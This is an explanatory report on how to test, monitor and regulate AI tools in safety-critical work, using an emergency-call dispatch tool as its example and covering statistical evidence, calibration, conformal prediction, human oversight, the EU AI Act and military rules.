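Ten years later, Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis, has almost reached the first figure of 275 million miles. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. It acknowledges that it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. The 275 million miles also assumed no deaths, and *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes one from September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back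 of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another vehicle.

Outside researchers have confirmed much of the benefit. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police than for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4 per cent higher than for human drivers. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study, and freeways account for 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Waymo later started a freeway service but had to pause it in May 2026 to fix how its cars dealt with construction sites, a problem that millions of miles on city streets could not have revealed.

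### When the arithmetic does not apply

The rule of three assumes that the test calls resemble the calls the tool will handle in use. Suppose a third person, such as an interpreter, joins 5 per cent of this centre's calls, and the tool freezes on one in 50 of those. The real failure rate is 0.05 × 0.02, or one in 1,000. If the test recordings include only two-person calls, the tool could pass all 30,000, and the team would claim a failure rate ten times too low. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same software can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers had no way to convert a failure rate from one environment to another.

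The test calls must also be independent. If a memory fault makes the tool keep freezing until someone restarts the computer, 30,000 calls on one freshly started machine provide much less evidence than they seem to. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models tests in which a failure on one changes the chance of failure on the next. If each freeze has a 90 per cent chance of leading to another on the next call, freezes come in runs of ten on average, and the team needs about 300,000 perfect calls instead of 30,000. In the extreme case, where the first call determines all the others, a tool that fails on one call in 10,000 has a 99.99 per cent chance of passing, however long the test.

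Salako and Zhao applied their method to a target of one failure in 10,000 demands, which engineers had used for a protection system at the British nuclear power station Sizewell B. They imagined an assessor who thought there was a 5 per cent chance that failures cluster. As the system passed more tests without a failure, the assessor's most cautious estimate of confidence rose, peaked and then fell towards zero. The fall makes sense because a very long perfect run can be a sign that the tests are too easy or that the software checking the answers is broken.

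The measured failure rate is correct for ordinary callers but not for someone who wants the tool to fail. An attacker with a copy of the tool could play it random sounds until it froze. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, this would take about 10,000 attempts, which a computer can make automatically, and the attacker could then use the same sound on every call. A centre can hire people to attack the tool first, but the faults they find do not give it a failure rate, because the next attacker will try something different. In war, an enemy will also change tactics after learning what a system detects.

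### Calibration

The Copenhagen model missed 15 per cent of cardiac arrests, so no supplier could claim that the tool misses fewer than one in 10,000. When errors are this common, it helps if the tool shows how uncertain each prediction is. A tool is calibrated if the risks it gives match how often cardiac arrests occur. For example, about 30 per cent of the calls it rates at 30 per cent risk should turn out to be cardiac arrests. A developer can check this on past calls.

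| Displayed risk | Calls | Cardiac arrests | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| 30% | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| 60% | 100 | 80 | 80% |

In this invented example, the tool predicts 60 + 90 + 60 = 210 arrests and 200 occur, so it looks accurate overall. But when a dispatcher sees "60%", the actual risk is 80%. The average gap between displayed and actual risk, weighted by the number of calls, is 5 percentage points. The developer can correct the display by replacing 10% with 5% and 60% with 80%.

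If the tool displayed 20 per cent for all 1,000 calls, it would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which patient needed an ambulance first. It can also be calibrated on average but wrong for particular callers. The calls rated at 30 per cent might include 150 from native speakers, 15 of them about an arrest, and 150 from other callers, 75 of them about an arrest. The true risks would be 10 and 50 per cent, and only the second is above the tool's warning threshold of 25 per cent.

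### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. Suppose the dispatch tool has to decide whether a collapsed person has had a cardiac arrest, a seizure or a faint, and the centre wants the set to contain the right answer 90 per cent of the time. The developer takes 99 past calls that were not used to train the model and whose outcomes are known. The developer then gives each call a score of one minus the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, so a high score means the model did badly.

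The developer sorts the scores and uses the 90th smallest as the threshold. In general, the threshold's position in the sorted list is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, for *n* calls and an allowed error rate α. If the threshold is 0.7, the tool displays every answer with a probability of at least 30 per cent. For a call with probabilities of 85, 10 and 5 per cent, it displays "cardiac arrest". For one with 50, 40 and 10 per cent, it displays "cardiac arrest or seizure", so the dispatcher can see that the tool cannot distinguish between the two.

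The guarantee follows from a simple argument about ranks. If the new call comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are sorted. It therefore has at least a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the right answer:

$$P\bigl(\text{the set contains the right answer}\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha$$

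The model can be a black box, and its probabilities need not be calibrated. A poor model produces larger prediction sets, but they still contain the correct answer at the stated rate.

The guarantee is only an average over all calls, according to *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026). The sets could be right for 95 per cent of native speakers and 45 per cent of other callers. If the other callers make up a tenth of the total, the average is still 90 per cent. Rare conditions have the same problem. Cardiac arrests are well under 1 per cent of all emergency calls, so a tool could leave "cardiac arrest" out of every set and still easily meet a 90 per cent target. A developer can set separate thresholds for different groups or conditions if there are enough past cases of each.

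Setting a separate threshold for each group does not protect against later changes in conditions. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) separates the error caused by differences between a group's scores and everyone else's from the error caused by changes in that group's scores between calibration and use. Calibrating by group addresses only the first, not changes over time or between hospitals. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) warns that the guarantee can fail just because some diseases are more common at the new site, and recommends collecting new calibration data there.

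Reliability can fall sharply when a model is used on data from a new source. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models that predict chronic kidney disease, using sets of possible answers that were meant to include the right one for 90 per cent of patients. The sets did so for about 97 per cent of patients in the original data but only 22 to 25 per cent in data from another source. Two of the models gave a single answer for almost every new patient, so a doctor would have seen no sign of uncertainty, although about three-quarters of the answers were wrong.

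A hospital that tracks how often the sets are right could detect a collapse like this almost immediately. If the sets were still right 90 per cent of the time, the chance of five or fewer correct sets in ten patients would be about 0.2 per cent. Detecting a fall from 90 to 85 per cent would take roughly 250 patients. The hospital also has to know each patient's true condition, which may take weeks to establish.

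### Unfamiliar inputs, monitors and fallback

Other checks can run before anyone knows the outcome. One measures how far a new call is from the training calls, for example by comparing the network's internal activity on each, and flags the call if the distance is too great. Suppose 200 of 10,000 calls are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 80 per cent of these and 5 per cent of the rest. It flags 160 unfamiliar calls and misses 40. It also flags 490 ordinary calls, so about three in four flags are false alarms.

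The tool may also handle an unfamiliar call correctly, and an input that looks familiar can be false. The outdated record of the school in Minab, for example, probably looked like any other entry for a military building.

A runtime monitor checks a system's proposed actions while the system is running. If the monitor rejects one, a simpler fallback takes over. In the dispatch room, a monitor could switch off the tool's estimate when the line is too noisy or the caller speaks an unsupported language, and the dispatcher would return to her standard questions. False alarms do little harm in this design as long as she asks those questions well without the tool, so the centre has to keep her in practice.

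Measuring how well a monitor works is difficult. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a monitor that can make a self-driving car brake. If the car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented a crash or been unnecessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and their answer depends partly on the simulation they use.

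They also give an illustrative log of 50,000 decisions with two false alarms and two missed dangers. If only 20 of those decisions involved a real danger, the monitor missed one danger in ten, which is far worse than two misses in 50,000 suggests. Many logs record only that a failure occurred, not whether it was a false alarm or a missed danger. Salako and Muhammad show that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to interpret them cautiously.

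### Testing the dispatcher and the tool together

A good tool and a competent dispatcher may do much worse together than their separate test results suggest. Suppose the tool detects 850 of 1,000 cardiac arrests in recordings, and dispatchers working without it recognise 800. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only 0.15 × 0.20 = 3 per cent of arrests, so a manager might expect them to recognise 970 together, but the actual number could be much lower.

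| | Cardiac arrests | Recognised by the dispatcher |
|---|---|---|
| Tool gives a warning | 850 | 816 |
| Tool gives no warning | 150 | 15 |
| Total | 1,000 | 831 |

The dispatcher dismisses 4 per cent of the correct warnings, perhaps because she has seen so many false ones. She recognises only a tenth of the arrests that the tool misses, because calls that are hard for the tool are often hard for her too, and she may listen less carefully when there is no warning. Together they recognise 139 fewer arrests than the manager expected, and fewer than the tool detects alone. The manager could not have predicted this from separate tests of the tool and the dispatcher, because neither test measures how she responds to the tool's warnings or to their absence.

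A joint test of dispatchers and the tool should therefore take place in a working control room or a close copy of it, with shifts of normal length, other calls waiting and the usual false alarms. The testers plant wrong warnings and missed cardiac arrests without telling dispatchers which calls contain them. They count separately how often dispatchers override right and wrong outputs, and compare the results with those of dispatchers working without the tool.

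The rule of three also applies to people. If dispatchers catch all 30 planted errors, the testers can claim only that dispatchers miss fewer than about 10 per cent of such errors. To claim fewer than 1 per cent, they need 300 planted errors without a miss. If errors must also be as rare as in real use, say one call in 100, the test needs 30,000 calls. A centre could compromise by running a short test with many errors to find out which kinds dispatchers can catch, and a much longer one with few errors to see whether they stay alert. Thirty errors caught by one excellent dispatcher are weaker evidence than 30 caught across the whole staff.

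If the tool sends ambulances itself, the testers have to measure whether a dispatcher can stop it in time. She has to notice the mistake, decide to intervene and press the button, and then the system has to respond. Even if this takes 16 seconds on average and the ambulance leaves after 20, a quarter of attempts could take more than 20 seconds, and she would then fail to stop one wrong dispatch in four. The testers should report the share of attempts that succeed, including those made while she is on another call.

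Supervision also becomes harder when little happens. Partly automated cars need a driver who is ready to take over at all times, but IIHS notes that monotony can tire drivers and that many trust the cars too much. A ten-minute demonstration with an alert operator would not reveal either problem.

### Logs and incident reports

Once the tool is in use, the centre can learn from every call if it keeps the right records. For each call, the log should include the software version, the sound and transcript the tool received, its estimate, what appeared on the screen and when, what the dispatcher did, and what the ambulance crew found. Without the screen record, an investigator cannot tell whether the dispatcher ignored a warning or was never shown it. The crew's findings are essential because a missed arrest produces no alarm, so the centre may not otherwise learn of it.

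Incident counts are hard to interpret without knowing how much a system is used. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared reported self-driving car incidents with the miles driven in California. The number of incidents rose very slightly over time while the rate per mile fell. Neither trend was statistically significant, but the comparison illustrates how incidents can increase as a fleet grows even if the cars are no more dangerous per mile.

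American companies have to report crashes of self-driving cars to the government, but not how many miles the cars drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but IIHS could not calculate crash rates for the other companies. IIHS also had to read the crash descriptions one by one to compare the cars fairly with human drivers, and judged that only 22 per cent of 736 crashes were serious enough for an ordinary driver to report. A supplier of dispatch software could avoid these problems by agreeing with its customers on what counts as an incident and publishing the number of calls the software has processed.

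### Retesting after an update

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that test results apply to the version tested. Even an update that repairs a fault can introduce a worse one. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a bad repair can do unlimited harm, and that the usual way to regain confidence is to run the new version for a long time without failure. If the supplier updates the dispatch tool every month and the centre needs 30,000 calls to support its claim about freezing, the centre may never finish testing one version before the next arrives.

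Repairs also bring smaller and smaller gains. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, the expected running time to the next failure rose from about 289 units after 40 repairs to 1,054 after 130. This was less than a fourfold improvement, but reaching the second figure took almost twelve times as much testing as reaching the first. Gains slow down because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first.

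Waymo pools the miles from many software releases because dividing them by release would leave too few to judge each one. The pooled data are good evidence about the service as a whole but weaker evidence about the current release. Waymo therefore evaluates each new release separately before using it.

A call centre can do something similar by running the old and new versions on the same stored calls and examining every output that changes. Suppose 60 of 10,000 outputs change, 40 for the better and 20 for the worse. Accuracy rises by 0.2 percentage points, but all 20 new errors might concern children. Dispatchers who had learned when to doubt the old version would also have to learn the new version's weaknesses. After this comparison, the centre could run the new version on live calls without displaying its warnings, then introduce it at a few desks and repeat a short joint test. It should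 also add new calls to the stored ones, or the supplier may gradually fit the tool to the test.

A claim of reliability is harder to support for a general-purpose language model, because nobody can list the tasks people will use it for. A tool that only detects cardiac arrests can be tested on a representative sample of calls. If dispatchers can type any question, there is no fixed population of questions to sample from, and a small change in wording can change the answer. Asking the same question 30,000 times produces closely related answers, which provide little evidence about other questions.

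The centre can make the problem manageable by limiting the model to named tasks, such as summarising a call or translating a caller's words, and testing each one. With 20 tasks and a target of one failure in 10,000 for each, it would need 600,000 trials in total without a failure, so it will probably have to accept weaker claims for most tasks. The log needs to include the full question, the model's version and settings, and any documents it used. If a dispatcher starts asking for drug doses, which nobody has tested, the centre can find those questions in the log and either block them or test the model on them before anyone relies on the answers.

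## What laws and regulators require and what audits find

Joint tests of dispatchers and software cost money and take staff off the phones, so whether a call centre runs them depends partly on whether anyone can require it to. The main law in the European Union is the AI Act, which places duties on the suppliers and users of high-risk systems. Armed forces write their own rules, and aviation and nuclear regulators are adapting procedures that predate modern AI. Nearly all these rules require people to understand and control the system, but few specify how to prove that they do.

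### Which rules cover the dispatch tool

The AI Act classes software that evaluates emergency calls as high-risk. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives an example very like the dispatch tool. The system transcribes a call as it happens, compares it with past calls and checks for signs of a life-threatening emergency. It is high-risk even though it only assists the call-taker. Software that transcribes calls on a poor line and picks out important keywords is not high-risk, because it does not classify the call.

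A supplier could therefore avoid the high-risk duties by deleting the risk estimate and selling a transcript with "not breathing" in bold type, unless the product fell into another high-risk category. Yet one wrongly transcribed word could mislead a dispatcher as badly as a wrong estimate.

The Act also exempts systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", according to the copy of *Article 2* published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The Act would therefore cover the dispatch tool in a city ambulance service but not in a control room that served only an army. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that national security is hard to separate from public security. For example, a police force and an intelligence service might use the same software against the same threat and disagree about whether the Act applied.

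Military AI is mostly subject to each country's own rules. On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules for autonomous weapons, The Science Diplomat reported. Experts have two years to write the text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

### A later start and a way round it

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emergency calls, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) puts medical devices in the second group and notes that the new dates are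 fixed, whether or not the standards are ready.

Systems already on the market are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption covers every copy of a model, so a supplier who sells one copy before the deadline can keep selling that model afterwards.

| Dispatch tool | When the duties begin |
|---|---|
| First sold in January 2028 | Immediately |
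| First sold in November 2027, for public ambulance services | By 2 August 2030 |
| First sold in November 2027, for private ambulance companies | Only after a significant design change |

Critics quoted in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) expect companies to rush risky products to market before the deadline. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the exemption for products released before then a loophole. The exemption could also discourage repairs, because a supplier who finds a serious fault in an exempt tool may prefer a small patch to a redesign that would make the tool subject to the full set of duties.

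### Explanation

Article 13 of the Act covers what the supplier tells the organisation that uses the system (the "deployer"). According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, the system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". The supplier must also provide instructions stating the system's purpose, its accuracy in tests, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy and, "when appropriate", how it performs for particular groups of people. Information about the system's technical ability to explain its output is required only "where applicable".

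A black box that gives no reasons for its warnings could probably meet this requirement. The dispatch tool's supplier would need test results broken down by language and line quality, and evidence that dispatchers understand what the display means. Feature attributions would not replace that evidence, and they could mislead dispatchers who subtracted them from the risk.

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and for the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

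If a man dies because no ambulance came in time, the call centre might tell his family that the tool had estimated the risk at 12 per cent and given no warning, and that the dispatcher had understood from the caller that the man was breathing. To give that answer, the centre needs a log of the call, the screen and the dispatcher's decision, but not SHAP or any other method of explaining the model.

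BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from a European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, argues that the information must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The family could use the centre's answer to dispute whether he was breathing, but they could not learn from it that the tool often misses cardiac arrests when callers have their accent. The supplier's instructions might include that information, but Article 13 entitles the call centre, not the family, to receive them.

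It is also uncertain how far the family could rely on Article 86. The centre might argue that a dispatcher who saw no warning did not decide "on the basis of" the tool's output. The starting date is unclear too. Article 86 seems to have applied since 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus did not postpone it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the section of the Act that defines them does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

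The UK MoD's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) sets a broader requirement. AI systems and their outputs must be "appropriately understood by relevant individuals", and the means of understanding them must be part of the design. People in different roles need to understand different things, so the evidence would have to cover each role. For instance, an analyst might have to predict the conditions in which a target-recognition system fails, and an engineer might have to trace a known fault to its cause.

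### Human oversight

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the supplier of a high-risk system to deliver it in a form that enables the people supervising it to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The article doesn't prescribe tests, but a call centre could gather evidence on each of the five.

| What supervisors must be able to do | Evidence that dispatchers can do it |
|---|---|
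| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it | They can name the kinds of call on which the tool fails |
| Remain aware of automation bias | They reject wrong warnings that testers have planted |
| Interpret the output correctly | They know how often a call rated at 60 per cent is an arrest |
| Disregard or override the output | Logs contain overrides, and managers do not punish reasonable ones |
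| Stop the system safely | They succeed in timed attempts, including during another call |

The evidence in the second row goes beyond what the law requires. A supplier only has to enable people to remain aware of automation bias, so a paragraph in the manual might satisfy the law even if dispatchers kept accepting wrong outputs. Awareness can also lead people to reject correct outputs, which may be why the Australian cadets ignored correct labels.

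*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on suppliers does not adequately address the design and context that cause the bias. In a dispatch room, for example, the employer decides how many people are on shift and how many calls each handles. The Act does give employers some duties as deployers. Article 26(2), as summarised in *EU AI Act human oversight*, makes them responsible for the competence, training, authority and support of the people who oversee the system.

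Neither article specifies how much time these people need. A court could infer a minimum from the requirement in Article 14 that people can oversee the system "effectively", but the dispatcher with three seconds to use an override button has no guarantee that it would. The rules on skill have become weaker. Suppliers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Since the European Union amended the Act, they have to support the development of that knowledge but don't have to guarantee any particular level.

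The Act is stricter about software that identifies people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for police and border control. Two people who compare the same blurred photographs can easily make the same mistake, as the reviewers did before the Minab strike when they relied on the same outdated record. A useful test would measure how often the second person rejects a false match that the first has accepted.

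In the United States, Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The current text dates from 2023, and Military Times still described it as the Pentagon's rule in September 2026. The appropriate level can vary. It might mean deciding when to switch on a missile-defence system, or examining every target in a planned strike. In either case, evidence would have to show that people can make that judgement in the time available. Because the directive covers weapons, it may not apply to software that only proposes targets.

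The UK MoD's JSP 936 covers decision-support systems. If an AI gives an operator "advice", the MoD expects the people responsible for the system to identify other sources of information and where each comes from, so that they can tell how much the AI influences the operator's decision. This is close to what the reviewers at Minab lacked. However, JSP 936 uses "should" for this identification of sources, while many of its other requirements use "must".

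Nuclear operators may have an even harder task. In March 2026 the consultancy Adelard completed *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation. The study, which is non-binding advice, says operators may have to act as "intelligent supervisors" who recognise the symptoms of an AI fault as it develops and diagnose the cause. Having a stop button doesn't prove that operators can do this. The regulator would need to see them detect and diagnose planted faults in a simulator, preferably after hours of normal operation.

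### Evidence before use

The AI Act requires suppliers to write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance and to tell deployers what accuracy to expect. It does not set a minimum accuracy for tools like the dispatch tool. A supplier could therefore truthfully report that the tool misses 15 per cent of cardiac arrests, and any dispute would be about whether that is good enough for its purpose.

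JSP 936 requires confidence in a system to be "commensurate with the reliance placed upon it", so the amount of evidence needed depends on how the system will be used. A few hundred test calls without a freeze might be enough if the dispatch tool only reminded dispatchers to ask about breathing, but the centre might want tens of thousands if it sent ambulances by itself.

For civilian products, the UK MoD also requires staff to identify the "military delta", the difference between the conditions the product was designed for and those the forces will use it in, and then test how much performance drops. A field hospital that adopted the dispatch tool would have to test it with radio calls, background gunfire and soldiers describing one another's wounds, and consider whether an enemy could deliberately confuse it.

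JSP 936 allows exceptions if compliance is impossible, as long as staff assess and manage the extra risk. This makes sense in a war, where waiting for evidence can also get people killed. Because of these exceptions, outsiders who know that a system complies with the policy still have to ask which requirements the project set aside.

The 2023 version of the American directive requires realistic testing of weapons before use. For some autonomous weapons, it also requires senior officials to approve the project before development and again before the weapon enters service.

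Civil aviation is largely outside the AI Act, but under the Act the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules about AI safety components. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning gives a better idea than the Act does of what evidence developers may need. The agency expects developers to justify their data, training and testing, which it calls learning assurance. The paper also separates the explanations that engineers and investigators need from those that pilots or controllers need while working.

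Adelard doubts that testing can provide enough evidence for AI in a nuclear plant, because the AI has no complete specification and its reasoning is opaque. It recommends studying the whole system, including the people, before analysing the AI component. If a model keeps learning during operation, engineers would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases.

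Many of the proposed nuclear uses are in design and maintenance, where checking the output may be easier. If a model predicts that a pump is about to fail, an engineer can inspect the pump. In 2023 the regulator helped fund a trial in which Adelard wrote sample safety, security and environment cases for AI systems, to find out which parts were hard to justify.

### Independent checking

Suppliers of most high-risk systems listed in the AI Act can assess their own compliance. According to the EU's Omnibus, biometric systems are the only listed use that currently involves an outside assessment body. AI in regulated products may also need an outside assessment. The supplier of the dispatch tool would therefore assess the tool's compliance itself, unless regulators also considered it a medical device that required an outside assessment.

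For systems it supervises, the Commission's AI Office can inspect a company's premises, order the company to provide access to an AI system and explain how it works, and appoint independent auditors. These powers could help an investigator after a death, but by then dispatchers might have used the tool on thousands of calls.

In British defence, "risk owners", who are responsible for the risk inside the organisation, judge whether the evidence is adequate. They usually know the mission and can see secret test results that few outsiders can see, but they may be under pressure to bring a system into service. A reviewer from another part of the armed forces, with the same security clearance but no stake in the project, would be less exposed to that pressure.

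### Whether organisations do what the rules require

Auditors cannot yet check compliance with AI Act duties that have not started, but older rules on medical software provide some evidence. The NHS has two clinical safety standards for digital technology, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products. *Accountability Is A Design Property* (Cockburn, 2026) cites research that found that only 25.6 per cent of the digital technologies deployed in NHS organisations were fully assured.

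Cockburn does not name the study, so readers cannot easily check its sample or how it defined "fully assured". The figure also covers digital health technologies in general, and the rate for AI systems alone could be higher or lower. The other 74.4 per cent were not necessarily unsafe, since some may have had good test results but incomplete paperwork. A complete file can also be wrong, as the Nimrod's safety case was.

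A low figure can also arise without widespread neglect if full assurance requires both the manufacturer and the hospital to do their part. If each did so for 51 per cent of products, independently of the other, both parts would be complete for only

$$0.51\times0.51\approx26\%$$

In that case, pressing manufacturers alone could raise the share to 51 per cent at most. The AI Act similarly divides responsibility for oversight between suppliers and deployers, so it could have the same problem.

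The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme deteriorated after it was set up. The department adopted a plan in 2022 to reduce and respond to civilian harm, and federal law requires it to run a centre for analysis and training. According to Military Times, the department's inspector general reported in May 2026 that staff had left or moved to other jobs, funding for a platform to manage civilian-harm data had ended, and a senior steering committee had stopped meeting.

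The loss of the data platform matters for AI in particular, because analysts cannot find out whether a targeting system leads to more mistakes unless they know which strikes involved it, what it recommended and who was hit. In its annual reports to Congress on civilian casualties, the Pentagon does not have to say whether AI contributed to the casualties. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed adding this information at a hearing of Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in September 2026.

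At the same hearing, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment asked to what extent the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its targets across thousands of strikes. Without those records, even the department can't tell whether its human reviewers are catching errors. Outsiders know even less, and Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch testified that information about military AI had often come from journalists and whistleblowers instead of governments.

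Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She doubted that a person supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene in time. She said AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. She recommended tests under realistic time pressure, including tests of whether operators can interrupt a system and whether investigators can trace its decisions.

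This was expert testimony and did not measure how often operators fail, but it fits what happened at Minab. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, added that small changes in input can produce very different outputs from statistical AI, and that investigators may be unable to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation. An audit that depends on this reconstruction could fail even if the military kept every log. Auditors could still compare the recommendations with what was actually at each location.

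### Buying assurance from a company

Many public agencies have too few specialists to test AI themselves. Singapore's Home Team Science and Technology Agency (HTX), which develops technology for the country's police, civil defence and other security services, has worked with the testing company Resaro since 2022. GovInsider's *AI for the frontline must be validated, not just deployed* reports that the two have signed a new partnership agreement. Resaro's platform runs on a network with no outside connection, so engineers can test systems for performance, safety and security without letting sensitive data out.

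A specialist company can develop tests that a single agency would use too rarely to justify the cost, and may recognise a fault it has seen elsewhere. Having the public agency hire the company also has an advantage over letting the supplier choose and pay its own assessor, because the agency suffers the consequences if a bad system passes.

Resaro still has an interest in the result, because it sells testing to organisations that want to use AI and might lose customers if it rejected nearly everything. April Chin, its co-chief executive, said people ultimately want explainability or transparency to give them "better confidence in the way AI is being used". But a good assessor should sometimes reduce confidence. If the dispatch tool fails on callers with a particular accent, the most valuable report would make dispatchers trust the tool less on those calls.

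GovInsider describes the platform favourably but gives no test results, and doesn't report how many systems Resaro has rejected or whether any later failed in use. An agency could measure its assessor's skill by planting faults in some of the systems it submits, though it would need more than a handful to learn much. It would also need enough in-house expertise to choose the faults and understand the report.

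### Protection or a place to put the blame

If the dispatch tool is wrong and the dispatcher follows it, her employer can point out that she was free to decide otherwise. Cockburn describes this as using the "human-in-the-loop" to launder accountability. People who lack the time, training, authority or information to correct a system become responsible by default for what it does. Cockburn's test is whether the person could "competently, reliably, and authoritatively change the outcome".

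The argument for keeping a responsible person is that rules and software can miss what is obvious to someone present. The September hearing opened with an example, reported by Military Times. In Kirkuk in 2004, the American squad leader Nick Ellison came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He ordered his soldiers to hold fire after he made eye contact with one of the men and saw panic, and the two turned out to be celebrating their brother's wedding.

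Ellison had authority, and he had information that no targeting database would have contained. Someone approving the same target from a list would have had the authority but would not have seen the man's face. Assaad, Dorsey and Renic, who edited a collection on military AI for the Australian Army, ask whether operators can realistically remain "something more than morally inert actioning devices" on a battlefield full of sensors and data.

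Daniel Seet, a deputy commissioner of the Singapore Civil Defence Force, said that the Home Team could not outsource responsibility to an algorithm because the public expects it to answer for the outcomes, according to GovInsider. Chin said that the operational decision-maker must take responsibility for a decision made with AI, but can do so only if they have confidence in the system.

These statements could lead to different results after an accident. Seet's makes the organisation answerable to the public, while Chin's could make the dispatcher responsible even if her managers chose the tool, set its threshold and decided how many calls she had to handle. An agency that cannot delegate accountability to an algorithm should not be able to pass it all to its most junior employee either.

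Suppose tests show that dispatchers catch 70 per cent of the tool's errors, and that the tool will make 1,000 errors a year. By approving it, managers accept that about 300 errors will probably get through, or three for each of 100 dispatchers, though they don't know on which calls. A dispatcher who misses three errors that year has done as well as the tests predicted, so it would be unreasonable to treat each miss as her personal failure, unless, for example, she ignored a caller who plainly told her that the patient had stopped breathing.

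Oversight duties can therefore protect people if the organisation must prove, before it uses a system, that its staff can do the job the law gives them, but the duties mainly shift blame if it only has to name a supervisor and install a button. The AI Act has elements of both. Articles 14 and 26 put duties on the supplier and employer, which a dispatcher could cite in her defence, but the wording is loose enough that some employers may treat a training certificate as proof of control.

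To make organisations produce the evidence, Cockburn suggests that public buyers could require it in contracts, insurers could charge more without it, and regulators could count missing evidence against the supplier or operator. People harmed by AI often cannot afford to sue or find out what happened, so he also proposes specialised bodies, similar to employment tribunals, with independent technical experts and the power to order disclosure. If the call centre had no record of what its screen showed, such a body could presume that the display had been misleading unless the centre proved otherwise. Managers would then have a reason to pay for the logs and the joint tests before the centre took any calls.
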